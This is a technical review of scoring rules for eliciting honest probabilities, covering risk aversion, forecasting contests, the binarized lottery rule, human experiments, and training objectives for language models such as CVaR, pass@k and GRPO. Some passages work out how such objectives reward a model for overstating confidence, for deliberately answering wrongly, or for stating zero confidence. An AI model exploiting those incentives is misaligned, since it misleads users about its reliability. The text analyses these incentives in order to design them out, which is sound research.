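Many systems maximise a total over an episode. Suppose the return is the sum of N quadratic scores on independent events, each believed to have probability q above one half, and every report is the same number r, which is at least 0.5. If K of the events happen, the total is N(1 − r²) + K(2r − 1). The CVaR of this total is N(1 − r²) + M(2r − 1), where M is the average number of events that happen in the worst fraction α of episodes. The report that maximises CVaR is M/N, or 0.5 if M/N is below 0.5.

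| Events per episode | Best report for a belief of 0.7, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.69 |

Luck averages out over a long episode, so the distortion shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of questions. This requires the events to be independent. A hundred election forecasts affected by the same polling error may behave like a single question. Under a variance penalty, as under exponential utility, longer episodes don't reduce the distortion, because the mean and variance both grow in proportion to N.

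The return may also include rewards unrelated to forecasting. If one of these is much larger than the score, it determines which cases are the worst, and the best report is the event's probability within those cases. This is close to the honest report if the reward is unrelated to the event. But suppose a trading system assigns a probability of 0.05 to a certain bank failing, and loses heavily whenever it does. At α = 0.1, bank failures make up half of the worst cases, so the best report is 0.5, while at α = 0.05 they make up all of them, so the best report is 1.

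A designer can avoid this by applying CVaR only to the other rewards and adding the ordinary average of the score separately. The system can then be cautious about harm or losses without distorting its forecasts.

Risk aversion also gives forecasters a reason to hedge one question against another if the outcomes are related and the scores are added before the utility curve applies. The earlier forecaster, with exponential utility, λ = 1 and the logarithmic score, reports a belief of 0.9 as 0.75 on a single question. If the forecaster has already submitted 0.9 for the same event and still believes it, the best second report is 0.5. The forecaster already loses heavily on the first report if the event does not happen, and a cautious second report limits the total loss. A forecaster who plans both reports in advance would state 0.675 twice.

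### Having a stake in the event

An earlier forecast is an example of a stake, a gain or loss that depends on the event and not on the current report. A stake does not affect a risk-neutral reporter's forecast. For anyone else, it changes the slope of the utility curve under one outcome, which acts as an outcome weight. Suppose a drought would halve a farmer's wealth and the farmer values wealth by its logarithm. Extra money is then worth twice as much to the farmer in a drought. If the payment for the forecast is small, the reported odds are twice the believed odds, so a belief of 0.2 leads to a report of 0.33. Paying even less does not correct the report, because the weights come from the farmer's wealth.

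Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, prove that under any proper score, a bonus paid if the event happens lowers a risk-averse person's report. If the bonus is a fraction b of the largest payment under the quadratic score, the person reports honestly only when they believe the event has probability (1 − b)/2. At that belief, an honest report gives them the same total income whether or not the event happens.

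They tested this in 2009 on 301 current and former students in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso. Each participant made choices about 30 events involving two ten-sided dice, with known probabilities from 3% to 90%. The quadratic score paid up to 4,000 CFA francs, about nine dollars, for one event drawn at random. Without a stake, participants overstated small probabilities and understated large ones, switching from one to the other near one half.

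Offering a bonus of 2,000 or 8,000 francs if the event occurred lowered most reports for probabilities above 25%, and the larger bonus generally lowered them more. The theory predicts honest reports at 25% with the small bonus, and reports below the true probability at every probability with the large one. The actual shifts were smaller than predicted, and reports for the lowest probabilities hardly changed.

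Multiplying the payments by ten made reports flatter, although the top prize was then slightly more than a graduate's average monthly starting salary. Hypothetical payments made reports less biased but noisier.

A chance to bet on the event can cause more damage than a fixed stake. Suppose that each franc bet wins k francs if the event happens and is lost otherwise. Let u₁ and u₀ be the slopes of the person's utility when the event happens and when it does not. Someone who bets part of their money, but not all of it, chooses the amount so that

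q · k · u₁ = (1 − q) · u₀.

The odds condition for the best report is

q · (1 − r) · u₁ = (1 − q) · r · u₀.

Dividing one equation by the other cancels both the belief and the utility curve, leaving r = 1/(1 + k), the probability at which the bet breaks even. The person expresses their belief through the size of the bet and uses the forecast as insurance.

Other groups in the experiment could bet up to 2,000 francs at k = 1 or k = 3, for which the theory predicts flat stretches at 0.5 and 0.25. Reports became flatter, but not completely flat, and the crossover was around 0.5 in one group and slightly above 0.4 in the other. Participants bet some money even on unlikely events and less than the maximum on likely ones. The direction of these effects supports the theory, but using its formulas to infer beliefs would overcorrect the reports.

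In laboratory games where players also forecast what others will do, an experimenter can randomly choose whether to pay players for the game or for the forecast. Armantier and Treich call this approach promising but mostly unproven. It cannot remove stakes that players have outside the laboratory. Armantier and Treich also cite a 1995 proof by Karni and Safra that one well-known family of methods cannot recover beliefs without bias when the experimenter cannot observe the stakes.

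Some prediction markets give traders a stake in the outcome through the payment rule. Under a market scoring rule, each trader receives the score of their report minus the score of the previous one. A trader who repeats the current market estimate therefore always receives zero, so risk aversion pulls reports towards that estimate instead of towards 0.5. With the logarithmic score and λ = 1, a trader with a belief of 0.9 who finds the market at 0.8 reports 0.86. Karimi and Dimitrov prove in *On the Road to Making Science of “Art”* that a trader who is not risk neutral reports honestly only if their belief equals the market's estimate. Reducing the amount at stake in each trade brings reports closer to beliefs but makes prices swing more.

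### Training on the best of several attempts

Reasoning models often get several attempts at a problem, and a checker then picks out a correct one. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k responses is correct. Max@k, the expected reward of the best of k responses, extends this to other rewards.

Several groups trained models on these measures in 2025 and 2026 because ordinary training can narrow the range of solutions a model tries. In *The Best of N Worlds* (Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025), ordinary training raised a coding model's rate of success on one attempt from 21.1% to 25.7%, but lowered its rate of success within 128 attempts from 54.1% to 51.6%. Training on max@k improved that measure by up to 3.7 percentage points over the alternatives.

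This makes sense for code, because tests can identify the best attempt. But nobody can tell which of four forecast probabilities is best until the outcome is known, and by then the forecast is no longer useful.

Suppose a designer nevertheless trains a forecaster on the best of four reports, all on the same event, and the belief is 0.7. If all four reports are 0.7, the expected squared error of the best one is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If each report is instead 1 with probability m and 0 otherwise, the best one has no error unless all four are wrong. The expected error is

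0.7(1 − m)⁴ + 0.3m⁴,

which is lowest at m = 0.57, where it is about 0.056. Honest reporting has almost four times the error. Mixing 0 and 1 isn't even the best strategy. Reporting 1 about 48% of the time, 0 about 34% and 0.5 the rest lowers the error to 0.046.

*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) describes how training moves towards such mixtures. Each response is credited with the expected amount by which it beats the best of the others. If three reports are 0.7, a fourth report of 0.7 earns no credit. A report of 1 gains 0.09 when the event happens, or 0.063 on average. A report of 0 gains 0.49 when the event does not happen, or 0.147 on average. Training therefore initially favours the outcome that the model considers less likely.

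If the model rates its own answers, optimising the best of k responses makes it overconfident. Suppose a correct answer earns a one-point bonus, each answer is right with probability q, and all k responses state the same confidence. Since a correct answer always earns at least as much as a wrong one, the best response is correct whenever any of them is. The confidence that maximises the expected best score is therefore 1 − (1 − q)^k. With four attempts, a model that is right 30% of the time should state 0.76. This is the probability that at least one of the four answers is right, but a user who sees a single answer will read it as the probability that this answer is right.

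Averaging the confidence score over all responses, and using pass@k only for correctness, removes this incentive. But the correctness bonus may become too weak, because an extra correct answer adds little when another attempt would probably succeed anyway. With k = 16 and one point if any attempt succeeds, a model that reports its confidence honestly scores 0.79 in total at 30% accuracy and 0.81 at 19%. It could therefore raise its total by getting more answers wrong and lowering its stated confidence to match.

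*Compute Aligned Training* (2026) presents training for pass@N as a cure for overconfidence, and *RiskPO* (2025) presents risk-averse training as one. Both use "overconfidence" to describe how often a model samples its most likely answer, not the probability it states.

*Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) shows that pass@K training multiplies the ordinary update by the probability that the other K − 1 attempts fail. If a question has two possible answers and the model assigns probability q to one of them, the frequency m with which it samples that answer settles where q(1 − m)^(K−1) = (1 − q)m^(K−1). When q = 0.7, ordinary training pushes m to 1, while pass@K training leads to 0.70 for K = 2, 0.57 for K = 4 and 0.51 for K = 16. Agreement among the model's samples therefore matches its confidence only for K = 2.

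No published experiments appear to measure the calibration of stated probabilities after CVaR or pass@k training. The predictions here follow from the objectives and don't show how far a real model would move in a limited number of training steps. Bereket and Leskovec's synthetic task, with success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, would be a good first test because it would need little compute. With CVaR taken over the whole batch and α = 0.5, reports should be honest for success rates between 0.29 and 0.71, and reports for rates outside that range should pile up at the nearer of those two values.

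### Contests that pay by rank

A contest with a single prize also rewards only the best result, but the attempts come from different people. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which one forecaster believes an event has probability 0.8 and another believes it has probability 0.9. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event does not happen, which they believe has a 20% chance. If the first instead reports slightly more than 0.9, they win if the event happens, so their own estimate of their chance of winning rises to 80%.

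*Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) models forecasters who care about both their score and their rank, and finds that someone who wants to beat a rival should typically exaggerate their probabilities towards 0 or 1. This also happens in practice. The winner of Kaggle's 2017 contest to predict college basketball results said he had modelled the other entrants' likely submissions as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

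Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honest reporting strictly best if the reports and outcomes alone determine the winner. Such a contest has finitely many possible results but infinitely many possible reports, so some misreports must do as well as the truth.

A lottery avoids this problem, but giving each forecaster a chance of winning in proportion to their score does not work. It divides each score by a total that depends on the outcome, and so weights the outcomes differently. Witkowski and colleagues instead adapt a method from *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, a 2004 article by Kilgour and Gerchak, which subtracts the average score of the other forecasters. With n forecasters and a score between 0 and 1, forecaster i wins the prize with probability

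1/n + (1/n) × (score of i − average score of the others).

These probabilities are never negative and add up to one. Since forecaster i cannot influence the others' average, the best report is the one with the highest expected score. In the example, if the rival reports 0.9, the forecaster with a belief of 0.8 expects to win with probability 0.505 by reporting honestly and 0.494 by reporting 0.95.

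Forecasters who care only about winning and have no other stake in the events do strictly best here by reporting honestly, whatever their attitude to risk and whatever the others report. The score must be bounded, so the plain logarithmic score cannot be used. For several events, the organiser averages each forecaster's winning probabilities across the events, which works even if the events are related.

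However, skill has little effect on who wins. With n entrants, no forecaster's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, no matter how many events there are. With 100 entrants and one event, misreporting a probability by 0.1 under the quadratic score lowers the chance of winning by only 0.0001, so forecasters have little reason to work hard on their estimates.

A second version holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of independent events grows, the probability that the most accurate forecaster wins approaches one. Reporting honestly is the best strategy only if forecasters believe the events are independent, so that learning about one would not change their beliefs about another. Questions that all depend on the same election would not meet this condition.

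## Turning the score into a chance of a fixed reward

The contest lottery keeps forecasters honest whatever their attitude to risk, because a better score changes only their chance of winning a fixed prize. The same method works for a single forecaster. *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (Hossain and Okui, 2013) gave the method its current name. It removes many of the distortions described so far, for both people and learning systems, but it fails when something treats the rewards under each outcome separately.

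### The procedure and its proof

For a yes-or-no event and the quadratic score, the procedure has four steps:

1. The forecaster reports a probability r.
2. The outcome y becomes known.
3. The organiser draws a number K that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of r and y.
4. The forecaster receives the prize if the loss (y − r)² is below K, and otherwise a smaller payment or nothing.

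A draw of this kind exceeds a given loss with probability one minus the loss. The forecaster therefore wins with probability 1 − (y − r)², which is the quadratic score. A report of 0.7 wins 91% of the time if the event happens and 51% of the time if it does not. Before the outcome is known, the chance of winning is

P(r) = q · S(r, 1) + (1 − q) · S(r, 0),

which is the expected score. If the forecaster values the prize at u(A) and the alternative at u(B), the expected utility is

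u(B) + [u(A) − u(B)] · P(r).

As long as the forecaster prefers winning the prize to not winning it, expected utility rises with P(r), so the honest report is best. The shape of the utility curve no longer matters, because those are the only two possible outcomes. A forecaster whose belief is 0.7 wins with probability 0.79 by reporting 0.7, but with probability 0.75 by reporting either 0.5 or 0.9.

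Some randomness is unavoidable if the forecaster's utility curve is unknown. Liu and Saona's argument shows this for exponential utility. Schlag and van der Weele (2013) prove it for general utility curves in *Eliciting Probabilities, Means, Medians, Variances and Covariances without Assuming Risk Neutrality*.

### Preferences other than expected utility

The proof uses little of expected-utility theory. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *Eliciting beliefs by paying in chance*, assume only that the forecaster has probabilistic beliefs and prefers a higher chance of the larger payment. A forecaster who gives a chance P the decision weight W(P) still wants P to be as high as possible. The person in Carvalho's example, who reports a belief of 0.8 as 0.607 when paid the inverse utility, would therefore report 0.8 under the lottery.

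Hossain and Okui's 2010 working paper, *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, extends the proof to the original version of prospect theory, provided that losing the lottery does not count as a gain, as when losers are paid nothing. This condition matters because the theory's weights on winning and losing need not add up to one. Suppose a person values the prize at 1 and a consolation payment at 0.8, and gives a 1% chance a weight of 0.055 and a 99% chance a weight of 0.912. They value a 1% chance of the prize, with the consolation payment otherwise, at 0.055 + 0.912 × 0.8 = 0.785, which is less than the 0.8 they place on receiving the consolation payment for certain.

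The forecaster must also combine uncertainty about the event and the draw into one overall chance. If the forecaster instead weights the chance of winning under each outcome, then weights the outcomes, the same weighting function leads someone with a belief of 0.7 to report about 0.9. This happens because the first weighting applies a curved transformation to the score before the forecaster averages over the outcomes.

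### Why the loss must be bounded

The range from which K is drawn must cover every possible loss. If K runs only from 0 to 0.5, a forecaster whose loss exceeds 0.5 never wins the reward, so any loss above 0.5 is penalised equally. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 then wins with probability 0.58 by reporting 0.7 and with probability 0.70 by reporting 1, and so does best by claiming certainty.

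A range that is too wide does no harm except to weaken the incentive. In Sandroni and Shmaya's example, the chance of winning is half of 2 − (y − r)², so it is never below one half. A misreport of 0.2 then lowers the chance of winning by two percentage points instead of four.

The survey *A Penny for Your Thoughts* (Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele, 2014) leaves the logarithmic score off its list of scores that a lottery can use because the score has no lower limit. An organiser can still use it by clamping reports to between 0.01 and 0.99 and rescaling the score to run from 0 to 1. Someone who believes the probability is 0.7 then wins with probability 0.869 by reporting 0.7, 0.851 by reporting 0.5 and 0.836 by reporting 0.9. Most of the score's range separates extreme probabilities from each other, so incentives are weaker in the middle. Schlag and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions,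 no other proper score with the same range matches the quadratic score's incentives at every probability.

For a quantity such as next year's oil price, the squared error may have no upper limit. Hossain and Okui show that the best report approaches the forecaster's mean as the range of the draw grows, provided extreme values are unlikely enough. If the forecaster's distribution is symmetric, the best report is exactly the mean for a large enough finite range.

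### Lottery tickets and random thresholds

Schlag and van der Weele trace payment in lottery tickets to a 1961 article by Smith. They credit Roth and Malouf's 1979 study of bargaining as the first experiment to use it to induce risk neutrality. Allen proposed a version for eliciting probabilities in 1987, with a more complicated random draw. McKelvey and Page used a lottery version of the quadratic score in a 1990 experiment on how people pool information.

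Another method is to ask forecasters at what chance of winning they would swap a bet on the event for an ordinary lottery. Schlag and colleagues trace the method to a 1973 article by Ducharme and Donnell. Grether proposed a version in 1981, and Karni proposed another in 2009. The forecaster reports r, and the organiser draws a threshold z between 0 and 1. If z is above r, the forecaster wins the prize with probability z. Otherwise, the forecaster wins if the event happens. Someone who believes the probability is 0.7 but reports 0.9 gives up a better lottery whenever z falls between 0.7 and 0.9.

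If every threshold is equally likely, the chance of winning is

- r + (1 − r²)/2 = 1 − (1 − r)²/2 if the event happens, and
- (1 − r²)/2 if it does not.

This is half the quadratic score plus an extra half if the event happens. The extra half does not depend on the report, so the threshold version gives the same incentives as the other procedure, but at half the strength.

The organiser can also draw some thresholds more often than others. If the threshold has probability density f(z), the chance of winning changes with the report r at the rate f(r)(q − r). The density therefore has the same role as the factor k(r) in the first section, and any density that is positive throughout gives a strictly proper score. An organiser who cares most about probabilities near 0.05 can draw more thresholds there.

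Random thresholds also appear in language-model training. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training a model on prompts that each include a randomly drawn threshold t. The rewards follow He and colleagues' basic scheme, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for an error. In preliminary experiments, the trained model declined to answer about equally often whatever the threshold.

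Averaging over thresholds instead of showing them to the model gives a confidence reward. Suppose a stated confidence c commits the model to answering at every threshold t below c. Tan and colleagues prove that if the resulting rewards are added up with any positive, continuous weight w(t) that keeps the totals finite, the model never gains by making deliberate errors. With w(t) = 2(1 − t), a correct answer receives 2c − c² and a wrong one −c², which is the same reward that Damani and colleagues use.

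### Two-valued rewards for learning systems

To use the lottery in reinforcement learning, an engineer scales the score to a number S between 0 and 1, then gives a reward of 1 with probability S and 0 otherwise. The average reward for each report is the same as if the reward were S itself.

Researchers already use this device for other purposes. *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (2011) studies a learner that repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. The paper uses such random draws to extend a method for success-or-failure rewards to any reward between 0 and 1. Qin, Jun and Zhang (2023), in *Kullback-Leibler Maillard Sampling for Multi-armed Bandits with Bounded Rewards*, call the device the "binarization trick" and describe it as folklore.

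Any increasing function of a two-valued reward is a straight line through two points. If f is the function and Z the reward, then

f(Z) = f(0) + [f(1) − f(0)] · Z.

Applying a square root, symlog or log-sigmoid to the reward after the draw therefore doesn't distort the report. Clipping the reward to [0, 1] changes nothing, and even keeping only its sign preserves the incentive to report honestly. But a function applied to the score before the draw still distorts the report.

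The table shows the best report for each objective a system might maximise when its belief is 0.7. "Best of four" assumes four reports on the same event, with a separate draw for each. The last row shows where training settles in a large group of closely spaced reports.

| Objective | Quadratic score as reward | Two-valued reward |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Average square root | 0.65 | 0.70 |
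| Average minus the variance | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| CVaR, α = 0.8 | 0.625 | 0.70 |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | 0.50 | All reports tie |
| Best of four | Varied reports, spread over the whole range from 0 to 1 | 0.53 |
| GRPO with division by the spread | 1 | 0.90 |

The variance penalty is a surprising success, because it can make an agent prefer a lower chance of winning. With penalty v, the objective is P − vP(1 − P). If an honest report wins with probability P and another report with probability P′, the honest one is ahead by

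(P − P′) · [1 − v + v(P + P′)].

This is positive whenever P + P′ is at least 1. For a belief q above one half, P equals 1 − q(1 − q) and P′ is at least 1 − q, so the sum is at least 1 + (1 − q)². By symmetry, the same holds for lower beliefs. Honest reporting is therefore best no matter how large the penalty is.

An objective can also favour dishonest reports if it transforms the chance of winning separately for each question. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) uses a rescaled reward as the probability of accepting a response. One objective it derives averages the logarithm of each question's acceptance rate over questions. If the reward is a quadratic score, each question's acceptance rate depends on its recorded outcome, so the logarithm makes a nonlinear change to the score before the outcomes are averaged. A model that believes the probability is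 0.7 then does best to report 0.62.

Taking the best of four attempts has a similar effect, because all four are scored on the same outcome. If all four give the same report and each has a separate draw, the chance that at least one wins is 1 − (1 − S)⁴ under each outcome, which is a concave function of the score S. Separate draws remove the incentive to give conflicting reports, but they move the shared report close to 0.5.

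### The cost in noise

With a belief of 0.7, an honest report earns a quadratic score of 0.91 or 0.51, with a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.4² = 0.034. The two-valued reward has a variance of 0.79 × 0.21 = 0.166, about five times as much. Qin and colleagues note that this is the largest variance possible for a reward between 0 and 1 with the same average. They also point out that the trick prevents the best achievable long-run performance in their setting unless the original rewards are already two-valued.

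Suppose an engineer compares reports of 0.7 and 0.9 on the same questions, where 70% of the events happen. The true difference in average reward is 0.04. If the reward is the quadratic score itself, about 84 questions are enough to make the expected difference twice its standard error. If the score is instead used as the chance of a fixed reward, this takes about 550 questions with a separate draw for each report, or about 375 with the same draw for both.

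Averaging many draws for each report would remove the noise, but the reward would then approach the original score and take many values again. If the algorithm already maximises the average score, the lottery only slows learning. It is useful when the score must pass through a transformation that the engineer cannot remove or does not know.

### When only the worst cases count

The noise also explains why CVaR can fail. At α = 0.2, the objective is the average reward over the worst fifth of cases. With a belief of 0.7, even an honest report loses with probability 0.21, so the worst fifth of cases are all losses. CVaR is therefore zero for every report, and the system has no incentive to prefer one over another.

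If the chance of winning, P, exceeds 1 − α, CVaR equals 1 − (1 − P)/α, which rises with P, so honest reporting is strictly best. An honest report of a belief q loses with probability q(1 − q), so the incentive holds when q(1 − q) is below α. It disappears for beliefs between about 0.28 and 0.72 when α = 0.2, but holds for every belief when α is above 0.25.

If the designer knows α, they can restore the incentive for honesty by letting the system win with probability 1 − α(1 − S) instead of S. The chance of losing is then α times the expected loss. This is never more than α, so CVaR equals the expected score. At α = 0.2, the chance of winning runs from 0.8 to 1, and an honest report of 0.7 has a CVaR of 0.79. But misreporting changes the chance of winning by only a fifth as much as before, so learning needs more data.

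### Several questions and one prize

When a forecaster can win a prize on each of several questions, the total winnings have more than two possible values. This does not weaken the incentive to report honestly if the forecaster believes the events are independent and the organiser makes a separate draw for each. A higher chance of winning on one question then improves the distribution of the total, whatever happens on the others.

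The utility curve matters again when events are related. Suppose a person with square-root utility makes two forecasts of the same event, with a separate draw and an equal prize for each. If they believe the event has a 0.9 chance of happening, they do best to report 0.83 both times. The lower report reduces their chance of winning nothing if the event does not happen.

The organiser can avoid this by picking one question at random and running the lottery only on that question. There is then only one prize, and the chance of winning it is the average of the expected scores. Honest reporting is best even if the events are related. But with many questions, the incentive to be accurate on each one is weak, as it is in a contest with many entrants.

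Some training methods deliberately add two-valued rewards. *RiskPO* groups several questions into a bundle and applies its risk measure to the total, because a single right-or-wrong reward gives too little information in the lower tail. Bundling ten independent forecasts would also restore an incentive to report honestly under CVaR at α = 0.2. With a belief of 0.7 on each forecast, the worst fifth of bundles averages 6.1 wins with honest reports and 5.5 with reports of 0.9. But if the events were related, bundling would bring back the incentive to hedge.

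### Dividing by the spread still distorts

A two-valued reward does not make GRPO's division safe, because its spread also depends on the outcome. If a large group concentrates on the honest report of 0.7 and each response has its own draw, the standard deviation is √(0.91 × 0.09) = 0.286 if the event happens and √(0.51 × 0.49) = 0.500 if it does not. The formula of Ye and colleagues then gives a target of

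(0.7/0.286) / (0.7/0.286 + 0.3/0.500) = 0.80.

With the quadratic score itself, the target would be 0.84. The noise from the draws also keeps the reports from reaching 1. They settle where S(r, 1)/S(r, 0) equals the square of the believed odds, about 0.90 for a belief of 0.7 and 0.76 for 0.6. The remedy is to leave out the division, as Bereket and Leskovec tested for ordinary scores.

### Stakes and bonuses outside the lottery

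Hossain and Okui point out that the lottery does not protect against a private stake in the event. A forecaster with such a stake may value the prize more under one outcome than under the other, and this difference acts as an outcome weight. If the prize is small, the farmer facing a drought still reports a belief of 0.2 as 0.33. Even a prize as large as the farmer's normal wealth lowers the report only to 0.28.

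In a learning system, any reward added outside the lottery can have the same effect. Suppose a model states its confidence in each of its answers, and the engineer adds one point for correctness after the draw. A correct answer then earns 1 or 2 points, and a wrong one earns 0 or 1. Clipping the total to [0, 1] gives every correct answer exactly one point. Stated confidence then matters only when the answer is wrong, so the model does best by stating zero confidence.

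The engineer should instead add the bonus to the score before the draw and use half the sum as the chance of winning. That chance is 1 − (1 − r)²/2 for a correct answer and (1 − r²)/2 for a wrong one, the same as in the threshold procedure. An honest model wins with probability (1 + q²)/2, which increases with its chance of being right, so it has no reason to answer wrongly on purpose.

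## How people report under the binarized scoring rule

The binarized scoring rule makes honest reporting the best choice for anyone who wants the highest chance of the prize and can work out which report gives it. In experiments, many people do not report honestly. Students in Pittsburgh misreported probabilities that the experimenters had just told them, and did so about twice as often when they could see how each report changed their chances of winning.

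### Lottery tickets and risk neutrality

The rule relies on an older idea, that people who earn lottery tickets instead of money will maximise the number of tickets they expect. Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink (1995) tested this in *Money does Not Induce Risk Neutral Behavior* by asking subjects to choose between gambles and value them, paying one group in tickets and another in money. The ticket group departed further from risk neutrality, and the gap widened when subjects had easy access to each gamble's expected value and spread. Oechssler and Sofianos (2019) report in *The Binary Lottery Procedure does not induce risk neutrality* that experimenters largely stopped using tickets after the study appeared in a journal in 1999.

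Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout re-examined the question in *Inducing Risk Neutral Preferences with Binary Lotteries* (2013). They suspected that complications in earlier experiments, such as strategic bidding, had hidden the effect. In a simpler experiment, paying people in lottery tickets moved their choices significantly towards risk neutrality.

Oechssler and Sofianos then ran two standard tests of risk attitudes on 119 people in Heidelberg, with each token worth a 1% chance of five euros. In one test, subjects picked one of four coin tosses. The safest gave 38 tokens on either side, and the best gave 72 or 16, an average of 44. Every option ended in a draw for five euros or nothing, so choosing the safe 38 only lowered the chance of winning from 44% to 38%. Only 34% of subjects chose the best option, while 58% chose one of the two safer ones. In the other test, 17% made the choices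 that maximised their expected tokens, and only 10% did so in both tests.

Their choices in the second test were much like those of 947 earlier participants in the same laboratory who had played for money. This comparison is weaker than a randomised one, but it suggests that tickets neither helped nor harmed. The three studies differ on the direction of the effect, and none provides reason to expect that most people rewarded with tickets will maximise their chance of winning.

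But choosing between gambles is a different task from stating a probability. Healy's lecture notes, *ExpEcon Methods* (updated 2026), describe the evidence on tickets as "pretty negative" except when experimenters combine them with scoring rules.

### Comparisons with the quadratic score

Hossain and Okui asked 153 students at Hokkaido University for the probability that a ball drawn from an urn would be a certain colour. The students knew how many of the 100 balls had each colour. After ten unpaid practice rounds, they played one paid round under the binarized rule, winning 600 yen or losing 200, and one under a quadratic score with the same expected payment for an honest report.

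The root-mean-square gap between report and true probability was 10.3 percentage points under the binarized rule and 13.0 under the quadratic score, a difference of 2.7 points. Hossain and Okui describe the improvement as 8 points, but that is the square root of the difference between the mean squared gaps.

Reports were also less flat under the binarized rule. When the true probability rose by 10 points, the average report rose by 9.2 points, compared with 8.4 under the quadratic score. Students who were more risk-averse gave flatter reports, but only under the quadratic score, as the theory predicts. A statistical test still rejected fully honest reporting under both rules.

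In a second experiment, 62 students in Hong Kong estimated a fictitious company's earnings from ten analysts' forecasts, for 20 rounds under each rule. Accuracy was almost identical under the two rules. The theory predicts this, because a risk-averse person whose beliefs are symmetric around the mean does best to report the mean even under the quadratic score, so the result shows only that the lottery did not make the estimates less accurate.

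Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012), in *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries*, studied beliefs that people had to form for themselves. Students in Atlanta briefly saw a spinning bingo cage of 100 red and white balls and reported the probability of drawing red. Each made a single report, so no one could hedge across questions. The quadratic score paid 68 students up to $50. The other 70 students earned points under the same score, and these points set their chance of winning $50.

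Reports in the money group were on average 14.2 points from 50%, compared with 18.7 in the lottery group. The lottery group's reports were also closer to the true share of red balls, with an average error of 12.8 points against 15.2. Both differences fit the theory that the lottery removes the effect of risk aversion on reports. Harrison and colleagues also estimated what the money group believed, after allowing for risk aversion, and found no significant difference from the lottery group's reports. But a typical session had fewer than 20 people per group, so this test could easily miss a moderate bias.

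A follow-up, *Eliciting Subjective Probability Distributions with Binary Lotteries* (Harrison, Martínez-Correa and colleagues, 2014), reports an experiment in which 126 students were asked to spread 100 tokens over ten ranges for the share of red balls. Average answers under the two kinds of payment differed by about two points, which was not significant. Risk aversion should barely affect such reports, so this test could show harm from the lottery but not much benefit.

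### Reporting a probability one has just been told

The binarized rule can be better than the quadratic score and still produce dishonest reports. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) compared reports under the rule with the true probabilities and varied how much people knew about the incentives.

In each of ten rounds, a computer chose either a red urn or a blue urn, and undergraduates in Pittsburgh reported the probability that it had chosen red. The screen showed them that probability, which was 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.8. They then saw two balls drawn from the chosen urn, one at a time, and updated their report after each. The prize was $8. The main analysis uses the first report, for which the correct answer was the probability on the screen.

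All students read that accurate reporting would give them the best chance of winning. In the full-information group, they also read how the lottery worked, saw their chance of winning under each colour as they moved a slider, and learned after each round what chance of winning their reports had given them. Other groups, each with about 60 students, received more help or less information. The last two columns of the table give shares of all reports for probabilities other than 0.5.

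| What students received besides the statement that honesty is best | Misreports, all probabilities | Misreports at 0.5 | Misreports at other probabilities | Moved towards 0.5 | Moved towards the nearer extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% | 28.3% | 17.2% |
| Full information and a calculator | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% | 16.9% | 16.4% |
| Nothing | 21.7% | 23.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% | 10.8% |
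| A brief description of the lottery | 24.5% | 19.6% | 27.8% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
| Feedback after each round, rounds 1 and 2 | 21.7% | 23.6% | 20.0% | 3.1% | 15.4% |
| Feedback after each round, rounds 9 and 10 | 34.2% | 25.5% | 40.6% | 8.7% | 27.5% |

When students had full information, more than half of their reports for probabilities other than 0.5 were wrong. The average misreport was 17 points from the truth, too far to be a slip of the slider. Only 15% of these students reported honestly in all ten rounds, compared with 50% of those who saw no numbers. Misreports tended towards 0.5, more strongly for probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 than for 0.3 and 0.7. Danz and colleagues fit a simple model in which the average report for a probability of 0.8 is about 0.71.

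When the experimenters withheld the numbers describing the incentives, misreporting fell by half and the students no longer shifted their reports towards 0.5. The students therefore understood what the experimenters were asking, and something about seeing the incentives led them to misreport.

The feedback group began without any numbers and learned them gradually. Its rate of misreporting rose until it was statistically indistinguishable from the full-information group's. Danz and colleagues treat this as further evidence of bias towards the centre, because misreports became more common for probabilities other than 0.5. But most of those misreports moved towards the nearer extreme. This may be because the more likely colour usually came up, and the feedback then showed a higher chance of winning for a more extreme report.

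The updated reports showed a similar pattern. When the correct answer was between 15% and 35% or between 65% and 85%, 11.6% of reports in the full-information group were exactly 50%, compared with 2.9% in the group without numbers.

Such errors can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues used 142 students from Santa Barbara to repeat Niederle and Vesterlund's 2007 experiment on why women enter competitions less often than men. When students did not see the numerical incentives, men's stated probability of ranking first in a group of four was 15 percentage points higher than women's at equal performance, and this confidence gap helped to explain the difference in entry. When students saw the incentives, the gap fell to a statistically insignificant 4 points and no longer helped to explain entry, so a researcher who showed them would have concluded that confidence did not matter.

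### Choosing among the bare lotteries

A reluctance to repeat a number already on the screen might explain some misreports. To rule this out, Danz and colleagues removed the forecasting question and asked 162 people to choose from a menu of 11 pairs of lottery tickets, each with one red and one blue ticket. For example, one pair gave a 96% chance of $8 on the blue ticket and 36% on the red, and another gave 75% on both. Participants chose twice, knowing that the red ticket had a 20% chance of counting in one choice and a 30% chance in the other.

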